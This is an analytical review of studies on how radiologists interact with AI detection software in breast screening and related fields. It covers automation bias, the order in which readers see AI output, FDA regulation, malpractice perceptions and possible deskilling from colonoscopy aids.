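One tomosynthesis product halved the reading time and another lengthened it by 12%, so concurrent AI does not inherently save time. iCAD warns that times may vary with the viewing software's functions, and being able to jump straight to a marked slice probably helped its readers. What the companies told their readers may also have mattered. But when radiologists read a tomosynthesis case in 30 seconds instead of 64, some of the saving almost certainly came from looking at unmarked tissue more quickly or not at all.

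### Cancers without a mark

Looking less at unmarked tissue does no harm if the tissue contains nothing important. Better software is less likely to leave something important unmarked, which is the best argument for showing its output throughout the read. Fewer false marks should also help, because in experiments by Zheng's group, radiologists missed more unmarked lesions when there were more false prompts. ProFound's result comes from a crossover study, which measures the net effect, so it already includes any harm to the radiologists' own search.

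This is a strong defence of the average result, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists still searched for themselves. When iCAD ran ProFound alone on the study cases, the software detected 59 of the 65 cancers. The six it missed all had a soft-tissue component. Radiologists using the software recalled an average of about 55 women with cancer. They could have missed the same six cancers and still reached that average.

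They probably did better than that on the six cancers, but it is impossible to tell from the average, and six cancers would be too few for a firm answer anyway.

The distinction matters when software performs worse than it did in the test. In the worst case, radiologists recall 94% of the cancers the software detects and none of the others. If the software's sensitivity then fell from 91% to about 82%, they would find 77% of all cancers, the same as they had found unaided. If it fell further, they would find fewer cancers with the software than without it. Radiologists who still search the unmarked tissue properly would lose much less.

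Software performs less well for some women. Hologic tested Genius AI Detection on 480 women with breast implants, 132 of whom had cancer. According to the FDA summary, it detected 76% of the cancers at the correct location. About 32 women in that group therefore had a cancer that only the radiologist's own search could find. iCAD's manual lists signs that ProFound is not designed to detect, including skin thickening, nipple retraction and changes since the previous mammogram, so radiologists need to keep looking for these even if the software's marks improve.

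Better software may also make radiologists less willing to search independently. In the trial by Gilbert and colleagues, 36% of normal cases had no prompts. At one of Transpara 2.1's settings, about 70% of women without cancer would get a negative result, and ScreenPoint reports that the software detects 97.4% of cancers on 2D mammograms at that setting. At the English cancer rate, a woman with a negative result would have about a one in 3,000 chance of cancer. The real chance is likely to be higher, since it was one in 730 in Lang's screening data for an earlier version of Transpara. But radiologists who see hundreds of negative results in women without cancer will learn to trust a negative result, and they will seldom see one proved wrong.

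Eye tracking gives some direct evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. Gommers and colleagues (2025) found that 12 radiologists looked at less of the breast when they used AI, and looked longer at the areas with lesions (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*). Their AUC was 0.93 without AI and 0.97 with it.

### When the AI suggests the wrong category

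Radiologists may also defer to the software about something they have looked at carefully. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine when it marks something, or when it marks nothing, even though one's own examination would have shown otherwise. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023).

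The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the American scale that runs from normal to almost certainly cancer. For each case they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

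| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it made much more when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced group chose the correct category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. This weakens the FDA's argument that a radiologist's final decision protects the patient, because the suggestion had influenced that decision.

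The percentages overstate the danger in ordinary screening because the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms (30%), and choosing the wrong category does not always change the woman's care. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it cannot show how many of the 12 cases the same radiologists would have got right without a suggestion. Some of those cases may have been difficult anyway.

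The result bears on cancers that radiologists see and dismiss, rather than on how they search. A suggested category does not mark a location, and radiologists could examine the whole mammogram before deferring to it. Having them record their own category first, much as Hartswood and Procter proposed for recall decisions, would at least show when they had changed their minds.

### New versions and the petition of 2025

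The reader studies described here tested early versions of these products. Manufacturers have relied on standalone tests for recent versions. iCAD compared ProFound Detection 4.0 with version 3.0 on 952 cases, 251 of them with cancer. According to the FDA summary, sensitivity rose from 87% to 90%, and specificity rose from 53% to 59%, or to 62% when the software could also use earlier mammograms. ScreenPoint and Hologic also used standalone tests to show that their 2024 versions were equivalent to their predecessors.

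Version 4.0 also shows radiologists at most three marks per view, whereas version 3.0 had no limit. Fewer marks may distract radiologists less, or may make them more confident that everything else is normal. A standalone test can't be used to distinguish these effects, because it measures the software's performance without a radiologist. The FDA also approved a plan that lets iCAD extend version 4.0 to other tomosynthesis machines without a new application, provided it passes further standalone tests.

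In October 2025, Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to go much further and exempt detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. Under the proposal, a company could sell a new detection or diagnosis product without review if it already had one clearance for any product of those types (FDA, 2025). It would also need a plan for monitoring the product after launch, with measures for transparency and training.

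The existing labelling rules would have stayed in force, including the description of the reading protocol, but the FDA would not have checked before launch whether radiologists performed better with the new product. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that entirely new products could reach clinics this way, in a field where prospective trials were still relatively scarce.

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to it. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that a company's earlier clearance did not prove it could develop its next product properly. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many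 of the applicants already had a product on the market.

The FDA disagreed with the petition's further claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, because they look at the same images. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy, and may find out only after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. If the software fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist may not know there is anything to check.

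## Showing the AI result only after the reader has decided, 2022 to 2026

The manufacturers' studies of concurrent AI did not show whether radiologists do better when they decide first and see the AI's output afterwards. Several research groups have tested this since 2022, though mostly on images other than mammograms.

### Veterinary radiologists and the provisional answer

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. The AI produced a confidence score for every finding and flagged those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional answer before revealing the output, and could then change that answer.

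| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

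The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group. The differences between the groups are small, and with so few people in each, chance or unequal skill could explain some of them.

Findings close to the 60% threshold give a clearer sign that the flags influenced the radiologists. The AI had almost the same evidence for a finding it rated at 58% as for one it rated at 61%, but it flagged only the second. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a difference of 28 percentage points. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%, a difference of 15 points.

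The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI result rarely changed their answers, revising only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of these revisions they added a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew one it had not flagged. The instructions for second-reader mammography products forbid such withdrawals.

Whether this reluctance helps depends on how often the AI is right. On the least disputed findings, seeing the AI's output immediately raised accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. At those rates, deciding before seeing the output would be more accurate only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. In cancer screening, a missed cancer matters far more than an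 unnecessary recall, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to which order is better.

For findings that needed immediate care, the order in which radiologists gave their answer and saw the AI's output made almost no difference to how often they accepted a flag (67% and 65%). For other findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, and those who had answered first wanted one 9% of the time. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have made those who saw its output from the start less sure of themselves, and asking a colleague is a safer response to doubt than dropping the finding.

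Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the provisional answer to add time. They suggested that the radiologists who saw the output immediately might have considered it more carefully. Times also varied so much between radiologists that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The experiment tested judgement more than search, because the form listed all 33 findings and even a radiologist who had seen the AI's output had to answer for each one. A radiologist reading a mammogram has no such list and can leave part of the breast unexamined without noticing.

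### Three reading modes in fetal ultrasound

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, compared unaided reading, concurrent AI and AI as a second reader in a randomised crossover trial. Thirty-six ultrasound specialists classified 709 images and video clips of fetal brains as normal or as showing one of nine abnormalities. Each specialist read a third of the set in each of the three ways.

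| | Unaided | Concurrent | Second-reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, all readers | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, experts | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| Accuracy, trainees | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Median time per image or clip | 6 s | 7 s | 11 s |

Second-reader use was more accurate than concurrent reading, and the difference across all readers is unlikely to be due to chance. But Lin and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a difference of at least three points would matter, so they recommended concurrent reading as the more efficient mode. For every 100 images, second-reader use would get roughly two more right and, at the median times, take nearly seven minutes longer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake. Of the 36 readers, 22 preferred concurrent reading.

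Lin and colleagues also recorded the answers that readers gave in second-reader use before seeing the AI result, and compared them with answers from the sessions without AI. Most sequential studies lack this comparison. Sensitivity was 73% and the AUC was 0.85 in both cases. If expecting help from the AI had made these readers less careful, their first answers should have been worse.

This is good evidence against a large safety-net effect in this task, but readers had little opportunity to search less. They typically spent six seconds on an image that someone had already selected to show the relevant part of the brain, and only 99 of the 709 images and clips were normal. A radiologist who reads more than 100 normal mammograms for each cancer does much more searching that could be cut short.

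### Wrong suggestions before and after the decision

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested showing AI suggestions before and after the radiologist had decided, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's suggested BI-RADS categories by one step without telling the radiologists.

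Radiologists followed the altered, wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own decision, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%), so deciding first gave them almost no protection.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things, in a way that makes reading first look better. The 36.1% can include errors unrelated to the AI, because a radiologist who sees the suggestion first might have chosen the wrong category anyway, while the 33.9% includes only answers that were correct until the suggestion appeared. The AI's influence may therefore have been just as strong when its suggestion came second.

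These readers may have revised more often than the veterinary radiologists, who rarely revised anything, because the changes were smaller. Moving a finding by one BI-RADS category can seem a minor correction, whereas reporting or withdrawing a finding reverses a decision. As in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggested categories tested the readers' judgement rather than their search. With only six readers, the study could have missed even a moderate advantage for either order.

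In a later session, the radiologists also saw heat maps of the image areas that had influenced the AI. They then followed wrong suggestions about half as often in both orders (17.8% and 17.2%). The heat maps may have helped them recognise bad advice, but they were reading the same cases for the third time, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment with X-ray images, also found that readers accepted bad advice after answering. Participants first judged each image on their own, then saw a heat map and the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Students gained about as much from good advice as the whole group did, but lost 9.6 points when the advice was bad. An independent first answer thus seems to protect people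 less if they have little confidence in it.

### Counting changed answers

Recording the doctor's first answer lets researchers count good and bad changes separately. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which tested doctors with an AI agent, defines two rates. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the doctor corrects after seeing the AI's advice, and the misleading rate is the share of initially right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones.

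If a reader is right at first with probability a, corrects errors at rate c and is misled at rate m, the final accuracy is

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c.

The AI improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than am, where a is the reader's unaided accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers the reader corrects after seeing the AI result, and m is the share of right answers the reader changes to wrong ones. If a reader is right in 90 of 100 cases and m is 3%, 2.7 right answers become wrong, so the reader must correct more than 27% of the ten wrong answers to improve overall. The same calculation works for cancers alone, with a as the reader's unaided sensitivity. In concurrent reading there is no separate first answer, so a clinic cannot count either kind of change.

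Some of the improvement after seeing the AI may also come from looking at the case twice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses chest X-ray readings by 227 radiologists, of whom 35 saw the AI's output only when they reviewed the same 50 cases a second time. The paper notes that any change in their answers combines the effect of the AI with that of a repeat look. The two-point advantage that Lin and colleagues found for second-reader use could also combine these effects. To separate them, researchers would need another group that took a second look without AI.

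### Marks from the AI or from a colleague

How readers treat a mark also depends on where they think it comes from. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with four human second readers and mammograms from 220 women. The second reader always saw the first reader's marks, drawn as identical boxes, and could accept them, dismiss them or add others. At random, the marks came from the AI or one of five radiologists, and the second reader was either told which or not.

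Across all readings, the second readers rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 13 of 316 correct findings (4%). They found the cancer in 20 of the 52 cases where the first reader had missed it. They were therefore good at telling correct marks from false ones, but much less successful at finding unmarked cancers.

Because all 13 of the rejected cancers had been flagged by the AI, the readers got less from its marks than they could have:

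| | AI as first reader | Radiologist as first reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

As first readers, the AI and the radiologists had nearly the same sensitivity, but final sensitivity was more than five percentage points lower with the AI. If the second readers had accepted the 13 cancers, final sensitivity with the AI would have been about 92%.

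This scepticism had an advantage. Adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI, mainly because second readers rejected more of its false positives. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who or what had made the marks, and 13.6% when they did not.

But the readers did not reject all types of false marks equally well. They dismissed 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcifications, 46% of those on benign microcalcifications, and only 21% of those on benign masses. Telling readers that a mark came from software may make them more critical, but it does not show them how to tell a benign mass from a cancer.

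Nobody in this experiment read the images before seeing the marks, so it is uncertain whether the second readers would have found more of the 52 missed cancers by searching first. But the result shows that radiologists can dismiss correct advice from AI even when they have not already decided on an answer.

### Where screening studies placed the AI

Large screening studies have tested AI on far more women than these experiments, but they were not designed to compare reading orders.

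Germany's PRAIM study used AI as a safety net. If a reader called a case normal but the software had flagged it as suspicious, an alert appeared and the reader could look again. This is close to second-reader use, except that the reader sees an alert only after calling a flagged case normal. Like the marks of 1998, the alert can add a recall but gives the reader no reason to drop one. Comparing screening with and without such software measures the effect of the whole arrangement. To isolate the effect of timing, some readers would have had to see the same warnings from the start.

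Sweden's MASAI trial used AI both to decide how many radiologists should read an examination and to help them find cancers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, without increasing false positives. The rate of interval cancers was no worse than with double reading, within the trial's allowed margin.

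If the AI had made radiologists search much less carefully, the interval cancer rate might have risen, so the result is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole. But the two groups differed in the number of readers and the help they had, and the researchers did not vary when the help appeared. The trial therefore cannot show whether radiologists would have found still more cancers if they had decided before seeing the AI result.

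Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI as a separate reader in place of the second radiologist. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that this halved the number of independent human readings and increased arbitration by 38%, while AI and one radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.02). In an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues, using AI as an independent reader reduced human readings by 41% and increased arbitration by 11%.

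When AI is a separate reader, the radiologist can search and decide without seeing its output, which protects the search from distracting marks. The AI's output is considered at arbitration, after both readings are complete, and the arbitrators must decide how much to trust it. In ScreenTrustCAD, they gave the AI's flags less weight than radiologists' flags, so some of the advantage of an independent AI reader may have been lost at arbitration.

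The success of a separate AI reader therefore supports keeping the two readings independent, but it does not show that a single radiologist should read the images before seeing the AI's marks. In ScreenTrustCAD, a cancer that the radiologist overlooks and the AI flags goes to arbitration instead of back to the same radiologist.

### The case against reading first

The most obvious drawback of second-reader use is the extra time. In CT, it was slower than concurrent reading in every study that timed the same readers using both. When Singh and colleagues pooled studies of each order separately, second-reader use added an average of 78 seconds per scan and concurrent reading saved an average of 11 seconds, although neither change was statistically significant.

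A trial can understate this extra time if some participants don't follow the instructions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis without images, clinicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they consulted the AI after forming their own opinion, and 631 seconds when they saw the AI's opinion first. Six participants had not followed the instructions, all of them in the group that was supposed to consult the AI second. Excluding them raised that group's average to 723 seconds, so they had evidently been quicker than the others, perhaps because they skipped part of the procedure.

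A clinic could reduce the added time by showing the AI's output only when the software flags an examination and the reader has decided not to recall the woman. If the software flags 5% of examinations, an alert would appear for at most 50 of every 1,000 women. At 30 seconds per alert, checking them would add an average of at most 1.5 seconds per examination. But the clinic would still lose the time that concurrent reading can save during the first look.

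Most of that time is saved on normal cases. Gleeson and colleagues cite screening data in which radiologists using AI read normal mammograms faster and abnormal ones slightly more slowly. But a cancer the AI misses will be among the images it presents as normal.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds but lowered sensitivity by 7%. It also raised specificity by 28%, so the readers may just have become more reluctant to recall women. The test set contained an unusually large share of cancers. The experiment does not show whether reading the images before seeing the AI result would have prevented the loss of sensitivity.

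Another objection is that people become attached to their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and that they regret a reversal more even when it improves the outcome. Seeing the AI's output afterwards also forces a radiologist to reopen a case that already felt finished. The veterinary radiologists who answered first rated the AI an average of 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although both groups took about the same time. Radiologists may stop using a tool they find annoying, which would limit how many patients it helps.

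But radiologists' attachment to their first answer also protects correct answers from bad advice. It does harm only when it makes them reject good advice. In the trial by Lin and colleagues, second-reader use was more accurate than concurrent reading, despite any such attachment. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* were also willing to reconsider. When they used the AI as a second opinion, the scores for their clinical decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

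Readers can also become attached to the AI's answer when they see it first. In a mammography study published in July 2026, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked less at these cases. An AI suggestion shown after the radiologist has searched the breast cannot affect that search, though it might still lead the radiologist to abandon a finding.

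In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who read first accepted 65% of the AI's flags, while those who saw the flags at once accepted 71%. This gives some support to the objection that radiologists who read first will dismiss correct advice, but both figures include wrong flags, which were nearly half of the total. Among the least disputed findings that the AI correctly flagged, radiologists who read first missed 8%, and those who saw the flags at once missed 11%. The difference is too small to show that reading first helped, but there is no sign that it made radiologists reject more correct flags of this kind.

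There may be ways to get some of the benefits of both orders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output at once but asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or get a colleague's opinion, when they disagree with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding. This would make them take the advice seriously, but it wouldn't help with a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist overlook, because there would be no disagreement. It might also encourage radiologists to agree with the AI just to avoid the extra work.

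### Mock jurors and the radiologist who looked twice

A radiologist may also have a legal reason to read first. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 282 adults read about a patient with signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

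*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a study in which participants decided whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the AI's result. Of the participants, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

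The share after two reads was close to what the researchers had found in scenarios without AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Reading first seems to have removed the extra blame that jurors attach to contradicting a correct AI result. It did not make them more lenient than they would have been without AI.

The radiologist who read the images before seeing the AI's result also looked twice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the order of the reads from the effect of their number. Jurors may have rewarded the extra effort. A version in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's result on screen would help to settle this. The participants also answered individually online, whereas a real jury hears lawyers and experts and then deliberates. The result also does not show how jurors would judge a radiologist who read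 first and missed something that the AI had missed too.

Jurors' opinions matter to patients because fear of blame can change what radiologists do. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing wrongly will count against them. Patients then face further tests and anxiety. In breast screening, where most of the AI's positive results are false, a radiologist afraid to dismiss them would recall many women unnecessarily. An unaided first read could reduce those recalls if it makes radiologists feel safer dismissing false marks, but the experiment did not test radiologists' behaviour.

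Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also reduced blame in the group's earlier work. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third when participants were told what share of the AI's negative results were wrong (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Giving jurors this information takes none of the radiologist's time, unlike a second read.

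### Professional advice on the order

In their joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn about automation bias and the opposite error, "algorithmic aversion", in which readers reject advice from AI. An unaided first read gives radiologists some independence from bad advice but may also make them less receptive to good advice, so the warning does not clearly support one reading order.

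Gleeson and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging in 2023, described most commercial products as validated for either concurrent or second-reader use, but judged the CT evidence on the two orders to be limited. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* notes that many approved AI products follow the second-reader approach. It describes this approach as useful for important examinations, and concurrent reading as suitable for emergencies and for analysing images during surgery. That division seems sensible, since a few minutes can matter more to a stroke patient than to a woman at a screening appointment.

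Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer procedure may need an initial unaided read, a written record of the radiologist's impression before the AI's output appears, and training based on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree. Their results support the record and the training better than the unaided read, because their radiologists gave up correct answers almost as often as they followed advice they had seen before deciding. A record would at least show when a radiologist had changed an answer.

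According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues argue that reading twice should, in theory, prevent anchoring on the AI's answer and reduce automation bias. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), however, Bernstein does not recommend it for everyone. He says the balance between reading time and legal risk differs between practices, and each has to decide for itself.

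## Whether constant display weakens unaided search over time

In the experiments on reading order, readers used the AI for a few sessions at most. Radiologists in a clinic may use it every working day for years, and this could change how well they read without it.

### Momentary reliance and lasting skill loss

A radiologist who searches less of the breast because marks are on the screen is relying on the aid at that moment, and will search fully again without the marks if nothing else has changed. A radiologist with lasting skill loss reads worse without the aid than before first using it, even when trying hard. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) attributes such losses to a lack of independent practice.

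A radiologist used to marks might, out of habit, search too briefly when they are absent, yet still be able to search properly when reminded. A single measurement of unaided reading cannot distinguish this habit from a lost ability. But a habit should fade fairly soon after the aid is removed, and it may disappear in a test where radiologists know they are being scored.

Relying on the software during a reading harms women whose cancers it misses. Losing skill at unaided search would harm them too, and would also affect every woman screened while the software was unavailable, for example after a cyber-attack.

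### What each reading order lets a radiologist practise

When software is used as a second reader, the radiologist practises a full search on every case and then immediately sees where the software's marks differ from their own findings. With concurrent reading, a mark may appear before the radiologist has looked at that part of the breast. The radiologist then practises judging marks more than finding cancers, and never learns which of the marked cancers they would have missed without the software.

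This argument is plausible but seems untested, and it assumes that the first look is a full search. The observers tested by Du-Crow and colleagues covered less of the image because marks would follow. A radiologist who did the same would be practising an incomplete search thousands of times a year.

The feedback is also less useful than it sounds. In Plano, the radiologists checked about 4,500 marks for each overlooked cancer they found. Better software would improve that ratio, but useful corrections would still be rare, and no software gives feedback on the cancers it misses.

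Concurrent marks can teach as well. A mark on a faint distortion shows the radiologist what such a distortion looks like, whenever it appears.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The closest direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a flexible camera and removes any polyps. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video, so doctors always use it concurrently. Researchers usually judge a doctor's performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous.

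Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that installed an aid in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial, and after installation the aid switched on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the three months after, done on days when the aid was off. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the aid.

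Before the aid was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall at several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior".

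A change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of skill, but Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* treats it as one. The researchers later described the fall in performance as happening "once AI was withdrawn", but the doctors were still using AI on other days. The study therefore cannot show how they would have performed after giving it up.

Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

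An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues suggests what such a habit might be. According to a letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov (published alongside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when the aid was on. This is reliance while the aid was on, and it could explain the Polish result only if the doctors there kept searching the same way on days without AI.

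### Other explanations for the fall

Osmani also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying.

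The suspension may also have changed which patients the doctors saw. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. But the later patients were slightly younger, which would lower it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

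One centre contributed a large part of the fall. Its rate dropped 12.1 points from an unusually high 39.7%, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean might explain such large falls. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

On days when the aid was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. The rates with and without the aid could both have fallen because the patients changed, or because the doctors searched less carefully and the aid made up for only part of the loss.

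If the doctors were searching less carefully, trials of these aids have a similar problem to sequential studies in mammography. Compared with the AI-off rate of 22.4%, the aid appears to add 2.9 percentage points, but the doctors had found more adenomas before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated the average gain of 8.1 points found in randomised trials.

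The fall might also matter less to patients than the main figure suggests. The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancerous, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But these were rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial decline in their detection.

In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said trials should establish whether the effect was real.

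### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an aid, while they used it, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this did not require laboratory results:

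| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing the aid than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, habit would explain the effect better than a loss of skill.

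The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against skill loss than it first appears. The experienced doctors had not found more polyps with the aid, so they may never have relied on it much. Their odds ratio after its removal was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so their detection rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one.

The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the aid, so they had more reason to depend on it. But they also had well over a year to improve between the first and last phases, and that improvement could have hidden a decline in their unaided search. Three of the seven performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

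A Japanese hospital that installed an aid in half of its endoscopy rooms provides a closer comparison with Poland, because its doctors also alternated between aided and unaided work. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in detection in the rooms without the aid. In those rooms, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, while those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. If alternating always weakened unaided search, detection there should have fallen over the three years. Ordinary learning may have hidden some harm here too.

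Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that cancers and high-grade adenomas made up a larger share of the findings without the aid in the Japanese data. They argued that the marks might distract doctors from serious lesions by drawing attention to trivial ones. The counts in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) give this limited support. In groups of equal size, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without the aid and 72 with it. The gap was wider for cancers, at 31 and 16. But the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and a few extra marks are unlikely to make a doctor overlook many lesions of that size. The reply attributes the difference to the patients.

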